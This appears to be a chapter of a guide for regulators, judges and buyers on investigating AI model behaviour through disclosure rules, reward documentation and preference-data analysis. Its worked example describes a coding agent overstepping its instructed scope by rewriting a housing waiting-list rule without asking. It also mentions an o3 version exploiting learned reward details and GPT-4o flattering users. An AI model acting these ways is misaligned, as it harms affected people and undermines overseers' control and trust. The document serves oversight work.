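These reports are limited because the developer chooses which incidents to explain and which evidence to include. Chan recommends that each report cover how severe the incident was, how the developer investigated it, what the developer fixed and what it changed to prevent a repeat. A reviewer should also look for a test of the explanation, such as retraining without the suspected signal. A single report may not show whether the problem was isolated, which is one reason Chan wants developers to compile reports. A habit may have no report because the developer never noticed it.

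### How much developers disclose about tuning

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The companies disclosed much more about how they want their models to behave than about their training data. The table shows ten of the companies and the average for all 13.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Behaviour policy | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
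|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 50% | 17% | 20% |
| xAI | 14 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 67% | 31% | 15% |

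The data columns cover all the data used to build a model, including the text from its original training, so they are only a rough guide to tuning. A few indicators concern tuning more directly. Seven companies listed the capabilities they optimised for in post-training, and eight listed the safeguards they added at that stage. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. About half the companies disclosed their training stages and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

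None of the 100 indicators specifically covers reward signals or their weights. A company can earn the point for training objectives with a clear general account of what each stage did to the model. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that IBM is unusually open, but a reviewer can't infer from it whether the reward behind IBM's model is public.

The scores are also becoming dated, since they describe the companies' leading models as of May 2025. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had replaced or tightened many indicators, so stricter scoring may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% the year before.

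### Open models and open data

Suppliers sometimes call a model "open" because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their models in the index but scored 32 or less. Experts can use the weights to run and examine a model, but the weights don't show what the developer rewarded. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that would let others train its model as well as run it.

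The index omits some of the most open releases. It covers only companies, so it excludes the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the data and code used to tune its Olmo and Tulu models. Nvidia, which declined to join the index, publishes HelpSteer, a series of datasets in which people judged models' replies. An investigator can follow a particular Olmo or Tulu model from its data to its behaviour, but to explain a model tuned on HelpSteer, they still have to find out what else went into that model.

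Public preference data may not record anyone's preferences. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs of replies, the developers seem to have labeled the larger model's reply as preferred without having anyone compare the two. Where people did choose, a reviewer would also want to see their instructions, because the same raters can make opposite choices when told to "prefer the warmer reply" rather than "prefer the more accurate reply."

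Public bodies can find well-documented models if they look beyond the best-known products. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B, from the Swiss AI initiative, came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9. The questions cover documentation in general, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the reward is public.

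### A worked example

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a clause about acting "within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy", which involves pausing for clarification or approval when appropriate. Suppose a city's housing department uses GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. An employee asks it to fix an error in how the waiting list is sorted and to ask before changing anything else. It fixes the error, then, without asking, rewrites the rule for applicants with missing income records, moving several hundred families down the list.

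The behaviour appears to conflict with the clause. Before concluding that it does, the reviewer should check the version of the Model Spec that applied when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI keeps the spec's history online. She should also read the supplier's system prompt. If the supplier told the agent to make related repairs without asking, that instruction outranks the employee's, and the agent may have complied with the spec.

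If she finds no such instruction, the next document to read is the system card. Chan found that it covers confining the agent to a restricted environment and avoiding actions that destroy data, but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the agent stays within the agreed scope or pauses for approval. Rewriting a rule destroys no data, so good results on the published tests would not be much reassurance. However, OpenAI may have tested the clause without publishing those tests.

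Several causes in training remain possible. OpenAI may have rewarded finished work so heavily that pausing seldom paid off. The supervised examples may have come from programmers who welcomed extra repairs. Or the training may have encouraged pausing, but only in situations unlike this one. The reviewer can't choose between these on the public documents, and so she can't write that OpenAI trained the agent to exceed its instructions. She also can't write that the agent malfunctioned despite proper training. She could write this:

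> The agent changed a rule that the employee had told it to leave alone. OpenAI's published policy is that its models should stay within the limits agreed with the user, and we found no instruction from the supplier that permitted the change. We therefore believe the agent acted against OpenAI's stated intention. We do not know how often it does this, because OpenAI's published tests do not clearly cover it. We do not know whether OpenAI's training encouraged it either, because OpenAI has not published what that training rewarded. Until we know more, the department should not let the agent change its records without an employee's approval.

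## Requesting what the developer has withheld

The housing department's reviewer could show that the coding agent had acted against OpenAI's published policy, but not whether OpenAI's training had encouraged it. To find out, she would need material that OpenAI has not published, and whether she has a right to it depends on who she is. Some European regulators have a legal right to know, at least in outline, what a developer trained its model to do. Businesses that build on the model have a right to less. Other reviewers mostly have to negotiate access in a contract or persuade a court to order it.

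### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the best-known chat assistants, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for this documentation. In it, the developer describes the main stages of training and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (recommended length 400 words), explains its key design choices (200 words), and describes how it obtained and annotated its data (300 words).

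This sounds like a duty to disclose the reward, but the form's sample answer gives little detail. In it, the developer reports training the model on a dataset of human preferences, to align it with human values and make it more useful. That could describe an honest assistant or one that flatters its users. The form also mentions "the relevance of different parameters", but in machine learning a parameter is usually one of the numbers inside the model, so it is unclear whether developers have to report the weights on their reward signals.

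Only authorities can see these entries. The developer gives them on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities must request them through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office can also ask for additional information it needs for its tasks, so an official who receives something like the sample answer could then ask for the weights.

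A business that builds a product on the model, which the Act calls a downstream provider, gets less information. It receives the intended uses, the types of data and an outline of how the developer processed them, but not what the training optimised for. It can request more if it needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. Suppose the hospital's supplier asks whether the model tends to endorse whatever relatives propose, and whether anything in its training encourages this. The first question is plainly about a limitation, but the developer could argue that the second is not.

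The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers who have not signed still have duties under the Act, but they have not promised to follow the form or the 14-day limit. Free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model has to document only its own modification.

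Anyone can read the public summary of training content, which the Act requires even for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The developer must say whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and name any models on the market whose output it trained on, including models used to provide feedback during reinforcement learning. The developer also describes, in its own words, any data it paid people to label.

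So the summary covers preference data, but only briefly. The Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources because it wanted to protect trade secrets. A summary for a model like OLMo 3 might name Qwen3-32B as a source of replies without revealing the key fact that that model's replies were always the preferred ones. Some models may not have a summary yet, since developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

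For the most advanced models, Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter also requires developers to submit their model specs to the AI Office, according to Chan. This helps an official learn what a developer intended, especially if the developer has published no spec, but a spec doesn't show how the developer scored replies. Chan thinks developers may also have to document how well a model follows its spec, though only for behaviours linked to systemic risks. Deception could qualify because of its link to harmful manipulation, but a habit of bluffing about housing rules probably would not.

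### Rights to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The firm that made the assessment told her it had given equal weight to certain data about her. The information it gave her, including her score, suggested her credit was very good.

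The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The equivalent for a language model is a counterfactual test, in which someone changes the prompt and checks how far the output changes.

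This right won't help most of the reviewers. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and the bank's chatbot made no decision about the customer when it reassured her. She would have a stronger claim if the model had refused her refund without human involvement. Even then, the explanation would cover how the system used her data. The case was about credit scoring, and the Court did not consider whether the "principles" behind a language model's decision include the rewards used to train it.

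If an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act also lets that person ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article doesn't mention rewards or preference data, and the organisation may know nothing about either. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so a claimant should check the current text before relying on this right.

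### Rules in the United States

A US executive order requires language models that the federal government buys to be truthful about facts and open about ideological judgments. Chan notes that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget gives examples of what agencies can ask vendors about, including "Actions undertaken that would impact the factuality and grounding of LLM outputs". That wording plausibly covers a reward for accuracy, or a user-approval signal that works against accuracy. It doesn't cover a reward for keeping teenagers talking, because the order and the guidance deal only with truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neither document applies to a city's housing department, but its procurement officer could copy the request into her own tender.

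California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. It counts fine-tuning as training, so it seems to cover preference data. But the law is about datasets, so a developer can comply without mentioning how it scored replies during training.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Reward signals | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
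| EU technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it | In general terms; weights unclear | Annotation methods, in general terms |
| EU public summary | Everyone | Left out | Brief description |
| Measure 7.1 | AI Office | Not through the spec | Not through the spec |
| GDPR right to an explanation | The person affected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | The person affected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
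| US federal procurement guidance | The agency buying the model | Unclear; plausible where they affect accuracy | Unclear; plausible where it affects accuracy |
| California AB 2013 | Everyone | Left out | Probably covered, in summary |

### Court orders and contracts

A judge can usually order the parties to produce documents, but in the bank customer's case the defendant is the bank. If the bank built its chatbot on another company's model, it may hold only what the developer gives to downstream providers. The judge would then need to order the developer to produce the rest, and the rules for obtaining documents from someone outside the case vary by country.

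Data protection authorities have a broader power under the GDPR, which lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks from a company that handles personal data. If the companionship app's model was tuned on teenagers' conversations, an official could argue that she needs to know how the company scored those conversations.

The procurement officer has the most leverage before she signs. She can require the supplier to identify the exact model version, give notice of changes and allow an expert to inspect the training records after a serious complaint. The supplier may not have those records, so the contract should also require it to secure the same rights from the developer. The hospital board has probably signed already and may have to wait until renewal to seek these terms.

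### Reasons for refusing

Reviewers have good reason to ask about the reward rather than accept a statement of aims. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) argue that an AI system's true purpose lies in the metrics its builders optimise. Their example is a pricing system advertised as reflecting market conditions but optimised to maximise landlords' profits. They also asked builders whether the metric matched their system's stated goal. Of the 25 who answered, 68% said it did, and the rest saw a difference or doubted that the metric was appropriate. The survey is small and covers many kinds of AI, so it can't show how often chat assistants have this problem. But if a third of a group that works on transparency has such doubts, a company's description of its aims is weak evidence of what it rewarded.

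Developers have reasons of their own for keeping rewards secret, and some are better than others.

Developers will probably cite trade secrets most often when they refuse a request. Chan points out that alignment techniques make models more useful and so give a developer an advantage over its competitors. A rubric that took specialists a year to write would be valuable to a rival, which is a good reason not to publish it but a poor reason to withhold it from a judge. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling applies only to the GDPR right, but other courts could adopt the same approach. A reviewer can also reduce the conflict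 by asking for less, since the hospital board, for example, doesn't need to know how the developer rewards good programming.

Developers may also argue that people will game a reward once they know it. This is a serious concern in credit scoring, where applicants can change what they put on the form. It is less serious for a finished language model, since a bank customer can't change the scores the model received in training. But users who know that thumbs-up ratings carry a lot of weight could organise to influence the next version. If the developer also uses its reward model to filter live conversations, attackers could use that model to find harmful text that scores well. Chan gives a similar warning about publishing the metrics a developer monitors.

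If developers published their rewards in detail, future models could also learn about them from their training text and exploit them, as a late version of o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. A few published reports might have less effect than the documents invented for those experiments. These are all arguments against publication, and disclosing the reward to a regulator in confidence creates little of the risk.

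Raters' privacy is a better reason for removing details than for refusing altogether. Raters who judged replies about abortion or suicide may not want their names in a court file. A reviewer rarely needs names, but she does need to know how many raters there were, where they lived, which languages they spoke, what they knew about the subject and how the developer paid them. If the developer replaces names with code numbers, she can still see whether a few people made most of the choices. The developer should take care with small groups, because a description such as "a kidney specialist in Luxembourg" may identify someone as surely as a name. Preference data can also contain users' private conversations, which the developer should remove or disguise.

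Finally, disclosure can create security risks. Data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests may include dangerous answers as the rejected replies, and a stolen reward model could help someone study a product's safeguards. A developer can reasonably withhold examples about weapons from a reviewer who is investigating a housing assistant, but it has less reason to withhold the examples about housing.

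### Showing the material without publishing it

In a confidential inspection, an expert whom both sides accept examines the records on the developer's premises or on a secure computer. She agrees not to copy them and reports only her findings. EU law has a similar arrangement for disputes over stolen trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that a court can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Everyone else gets a redacted version of the judgment.

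The weakness of this arrangement is that the judge or board has to trust the expert, who may have to trust the developer's selection. Her report should therefore list what she requested, what she received and what the developer refused. If she saw a sample, she should also state who chose it and how.

Query-only access reveals less, because the developer keeps the reward model on its own computers and the expert sees only the scores it returns for the replies she sends. For the hospital board, she could write two replies to the daughter's message, identical except that one endorses stopping dialysis and the other asks what the patient wanted, and compare their scores.

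She also has to check that she is querying the right reward model. She can resubmit 50 replies from the training records and see whether the scores match those in the records. If the developer kept updating the reward model during training, as DeepSeek did with its judge, she would need a copy from the right stage. The scores may also omit parts of the total reward, such as a penalty for length.

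A developer might worry that an outsider could use the scores to train a copy of its reward model. The developer can reduce that risk by limiting how many replies the outsider can have scored. Testing 300 conversations with two replies each takes only 600 scores, so a strict limit could still allow a useful test.

### Formats for documenting a reward

Most documentation formats describe a model or its data. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a format for documenting rewards. In a Reward Report, the developer records what it wants the system to optimise, how it measures success and which failures it expects. The developer also records who has a stake in the system, how it tests the results and what would prompt a change. The developer adds to the report with every update, so the report includes a history of changes. One worked example covers BlenderBot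 3, a chatbot from Meta.

An entry for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have read like this (the wording is invented):

> We added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. We expect users to find the replies more helpful. The main risk is flattery, so we will measure how often the model agrees with false statements and remove the signal if that rate rises.

A judge could learn from such an entry that the developer had foreseen the risk and what it had promised to do about it. If the entry did not mention flattery, she could ask why, given that the model spec mentioned it.

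A Reward Report wouldn't have revealed the cause of the goblins so easily. OpenAI would probably have written that the signal encouraged a playful personality, which was true as far as anyone at the company knew. Because the developer writes the report, it is evidence of what the company believed and needs checking against the data. A company that expects a lawsuit may also write every entry so cautiously that it contains almost no useful information.

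The closest format for preference data is the datasheet, which *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) introduced. A dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should use it for, including who collected the data and how much they were paid. For preference data, a reviewer would want to add questions about which person or model wrote each reply and what happened when raters disagreed. Even a complete datasheet wouldn't show how much weight the data had in training, so a reviewer needs both documents.

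Documentation takes time and money. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, lists demands on staff and the speed of releases among the things that documentation can affect. A small supplier might reasonably offer only a two-page Reward Report on the behaviour in question.

### What to request first

A developer can easily refuse a request for "all information about the reward", and one who agrees may send more than the reviewer can use. A request that names the behaviour and asks for specific items works better. The list below starts with the items from which a non-technical reviewer usually learns the most for the least effort.

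| Rank | Request | Question it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward signals and their weights | What did training reward, and what won when the signals conflicted? |
| 2 | Instructions to annotators, including rubrics and instructions to judging models | Did the developer ask for this behaviour? |
| 3 | Who the annotators were | Whose preferences did the model learn from? |
| 4 | A sample of the preference data, showing who or what wrote each reply | Did preferred replies show the behaviour more often than rejected ones? |
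| 5 | Query access to the reward model | Does the behaviour itself raise the score? |
| 6 | The reference model | Did the model already behave this way before the reward-based stage? |
| 7 | Changes since the last version | What changed when the behaviour began? |

Weights can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the range of each score. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and user approval only 0.1, but accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and approval from 0 to 100. A reply can gain at most 0.9 from accuracy. Ten extra points of approval are worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so a slightly more pleasing reply can beat a far more accurate one. The reviewer should ask for each score's weight and how widely the score varied in training.

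The instructions to raters come second because they are in ordinary language and are direct evidence of what the developer intended. If the companionship app's raters were told to prefer "replies that make the user want to continue", the regulator's official has much of her answer. If the instructions contain nothing of the kind, the raters' own tastes matter more, and she should look at who they were. If the annotator was another AI model, she needs its name, version and instructions.

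A random sample of the data may miss the relevant examples. If only 11 examples in a dataset of 100,000 showed a user correcting a fact, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The reviewer should ask for a random sample to see what the data is like overall, and also for every example that matches a description of the behaviour.

If the developer used only DPO, there is no separate reward model to query, so the reference model becomes more valuable. If the reference model endorses relatives' proposals as often as the finished assistant does, the reward-based stage probably didn't create that behavior, and the board should ask about the supervised examples instead. Some developers will refuse to release the reference model because it may lack the finished product's safeguards, but they could still run the board's 300 conversations through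 it and provide the replies.

The order of requests should depend on the case. When a behaviour appears suddenly, as flattery did in GPT-4o, reviewers should ask for the list of changes first. A judge considering fault should also ask for internal messages about the behaviour.

Whatever the order, the first letter should ask the developer to preserve all seven items. Signatories to the EU's Code promise to keep old versions of their documentation until 10 years after a model goes on the market, but that promise doesn't cover the reward model, the preference data or the reference model. A developer that replaces its models every few months may delete all three before a case reaches court.

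## Explaining behaviour from the preference data

A developer that shares its preference data might send 100,000 comparisons. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day would take 208 working days, and most of the records wouldn't give the rater's reason. Two methods can reduce the data to a short list of plain statements, such as "raters preferred replies that answered directly". *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the ways in which paired replies differ, then calculates which differences are associated with a reply being preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write principles that might explain the raters' choices, then tests whether the principles reproduce those choices.

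### What the data could have shown

Comparisons can reveal a preference only if the replies differ in the relevant way. Suppose an official wants to know whether a companionship app's raters liked replies that encourage a teenager to log off. If no reply in the data does this, she can't find out from the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the ways paired replies in a dataset differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences that predict which reply raters chose.

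What a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its replies were produced. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four replies to each prompt and instructed it to express diverse values, so the replies differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

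If a developer reports that its raters showed no preference for some behaviour, the reviewer should ask how many of the response pairs the raters compared differed in that behaviour. The raters may have been indifferent, or they may have seen no pairs that let them choose.

### Finding the differences with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues first run every reply through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then subtract reply B's list from reply A's to represent how the two replies differ. People can't interpret the resulting numbers directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on them.

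A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The first half turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 values, one for each "feature", and sets all but a few of them to zero. The second half rebuilds an approximation of the original 1,536 numbers from the remaining values. Training adjusts both halves to make this approximation as close to the original as possible. Only about four features stay active for an average pair, so the network does best when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. It is a bit like describing the difference between two flats with four words from a fixed list of 32, which is easier if the list contains words that apply to many flats, such as "bigger" and "noisier".

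A positive value means reply A has more of the feature, a negative value means reply B has more, and zero means the feature doesn't distinguish them. Researchers more often use sparse autoencoders to study the activity inside a language model, where they need tens of thousands of features, but pairs of replies differ in far fewer ways.

Using 32 features is still a judgement call. On Community Alignment, a list of 32 features included 24 distinct ones with reliable names, while a list of 128 included 72, with much more repetition. The longer lists did not predict the raters' choices any better, but a behaviour missing from a short list may have played a part.

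### Naming the features and checking the names

At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the replies. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate names for each feature.

They then gave a smaller model each name, along with 300 pairs not used in the naming, and asked which reply in each pair fitted the name better. If the name is good, the smaller model's answers should follow the feature's values. The researchers measured this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match, and kept the name with the highest correlation. They discarded the feature if even that correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

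On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The mean correlation was 0.33, which is still a loose fit. Movva and colleagues describe the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a name.

### Relating the features to the choices

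The last step uses the raters' choices for the first time. For each feature, the researchers fit this formula to the data:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The sigmoid is the same function that turns a gap between reward scores into a probability. The number β (beta, unrelated to the β in the KL penalty) measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and α is a constant. The formula includes a length term because raters often favour longer replies. Without it, the β for a feature such as "uses headings" could reflect raters' preference for length, since replies with headings tend to be long.

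The easiest way to interpret β is through odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The researchers rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies across pairs. One extra unit then multiplies the odds by e^β. If β is 0.4, it multiplies them by 1.49. A reply with an even chance has odds of 1, which become 1.49, and 1.49 / 2.49 is about 60%. In words:

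> When two replies were similar in length and otherwise equally likely to win, raters chose the one with noticeably more of this feature about 60% of the time.

The gain is smaller for a reply that was already likely to win. At 80% the odds are 4, which become 5.97, or 86%.

The paper's text says that one extra unit multiplies the *log-odds* by e^β, but it should say the odds. Taken literally, the text would imply that the feature has no effect at 50%, where the log-odds are 0 and multiplying them by 1.49 still gives 0.

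Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is easier to use but easy to misread. It is how much more often reply A wins when it has more of the feature than when reply B does, at equal length. In Community Alignment, the change for giving direct, practical suggestions is 36 points. The researchers randomly swapped which reply was A, so the two cases should roughly mirror each other. The reply with more of this feature therefore wins about 68% of the time and loses about 32%, rather than winning 86%.

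The same feature has a β of 0.39, so an increase of one standard deviation would raise an even chance only to about 60%. The two figures are consistent because the feature is active in only 24% of pairs, so when it is active, its value is typically about two standard deviations from the average. Two standard deviations multiply the odds by about 2.2, which raises an even chance to 69%.

### How much the list explains

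A list of plausible statements could still explain very little. To test this, the researchers used the features to predict the raters' choices and compared the results with those of a reward model they had trained on the same data. They scored both with a measure called AUC. Given one pair in which the rater chose A and another in which the rater chose B, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a better chance in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

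The features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766, so the named differences achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share varies widely between datasets. On data from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' replies, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the list covers nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. An expert who presents such a list should give both scores for the dataset in question, because a list like the one for HH-RLHF leaves out most of what a reward model would learn.

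Some raters for Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the researchers did not use these explanations to find the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair of replies, against 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is good evidence that the features concern things raters noticed, but weaker evidence about what they liked. The model was told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised a reply for discussing AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI".

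### What raters preferred

The table gives some of the results. The last column adds half the change in win rate to 50%, so it is approximate.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Wins about |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 35% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 points | 60% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 43% |
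| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 43% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 points | 26% |

HH-RLHF's raters disliked uncertainty, which is relevant to the procurement officer whose assistant rarely admits that it doesn't know something. In each pair, the raters may have been right to reject the uncertain reply, if the other reply contained a good answer. But a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid admitting uncertainty even when it has no good answer. Movva and colleagues note that earlier research found that training on HH-RLHF made models overconfident.

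The datasets also conflict over refusals. LMArena's voters penalised refusals more than anything else, and in the pairs with the highest values, the researchers found that the losing replies had correctly refused toxic requests. HH-RLHF's raters preferred replies that did not go along with such requests. Developers often mix several datasets, so the weight they give each one could determine which preference the model learns.

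The sustainability result shows how a correct statistic can suggest the wrong reason. The raters probably disliked irrelevant remarks about sustainability, not concern for the environment. In one pair, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing reply began with a lecture on sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is also a less likely explanation because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, including in answers to people who ask about it. Training could therefore discourage talk of the environment even if the raters had nothing against environmentalism.

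These results are correlations, but the researchers also tested the refusal result with an experiment. They took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, reversed the recorded choices, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. So these pairs did affect what the reward model learned. The researchers did not tune an assistant with this reward model.

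### Writing principles that reproduce the choices

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges replies by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues reverse this, starting with the judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same ones. The procedure goes like this:

1. A language model sees a pair of replies and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
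2. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random.
3. A language model decides which reply each remaining principle would favour in every pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
4. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by their number of right votes minus wrong votes.

The ranking favours principles that apply widely. A principle with 300 right votes and 200 wrong ones scores 100, while one with 95 right and 15 wrong scores 80, although the second is far more reliable where it applies. A reviewer interested in a rare behaviour should ask to see the whole list, not just the top few principles.

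To test the finished list of principles, the researchers give it to a language model and have the model choose between replies in pairs it has not seen. Even without the list, the model's choices often match the raters'. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-annotated comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often without the principles as with them. High agreement alone therefore would not show that the principles explain anything.

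The researchers made the test harder by reversing all the choices, so that GPT-4o's own preferences would tend to lead it to the wrong answer. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without the principles and 66% of the time with them. In a larger version of the experiment, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles clearly carried information about the data. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same principles, so the result also depends on which model applies them. Anyone who reports the agreement rate with the principles to a reviewer should also report the rate without them.

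Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of the proposed principles were too specific, such as a rule that the judge should select the reply that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the language model for more general principles and chose the most typical principle from each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs first and had the model write each principle from three pairs. The table shows how often each list reproduced the choices in new pairs. The unrelated principles were rules such as preferring cats to dogs.

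| Data | Original method | Second improved version | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs built from five known principles | 92.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| Real pairs with a large gap in ratings | 71.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF | 60.7% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

On the ordinary pairs, which are closest to what a developer would hand over, the improvement is about half a comparison in a test of 500. The extracted principles beat the irrelevant ones by only about four points. HH-RLHF was also the dataset the sparse autoencoder explained worst, so its raters' choices may be hard to put into short rules. Some datasets record a rating for each reply as well as the choice. When Henneking and Beger showed these ratings to the model that wrote the principles, agreement on the pairs with large gaps rose from 73.8% to 76.8%, even with the simpler of their two versions.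 A reviewer who requests preference data should ask for any ratings too.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten statements from each. Of the 50 statements from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles for LMArena described voters' preference for unsafe replies. However, the comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles also did better when the researchers tested both lists together. Principles tend to be broader than features, so an expert with enough time could use both.

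### Where the statements can mislead

Short statements lose detail, and two of them can seem to contradict each other. Findeis and colleagues found that choosing the reply that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM. This suggests that raters liked evasive answers, whereas the features suggest that they liked a neutral tone but strongly preferred informative answers to refusals. The model that applied the principle may have given more weight to "neutrality" than to the rest of the sentence. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several quite different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that someone could pick the one that suits their case. A judge who receives such a list from one party should let the other party's expert rerun the analysis.

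An average can also hide a minority's preference. In Community Alignment, raters favoured lists over paragraphs by a wide margin, yet an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If a developer's raters were mostly young graduates, a statement about what "people" prefer may not be true of the housing department's tenants.

The sparse autoencoder has a weakness in the bank customer's case. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a reply is true. They also analysed the replies without the prompts. Their method might well produce a feature called "reassures the user", but it would have trouble distinguishing justified from groundless reassurance. It would also have trouble identifying agreement with a user's mistake, which depends on what the user wrote. An expert can avoid these problems by working without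 the autoencoder. She would define the behaviour herself, have people or a language model mark which reply in each pair shows it, and then relate the marks to the choices with the same formula. The researchers did something similar to compare preferences across datasets.

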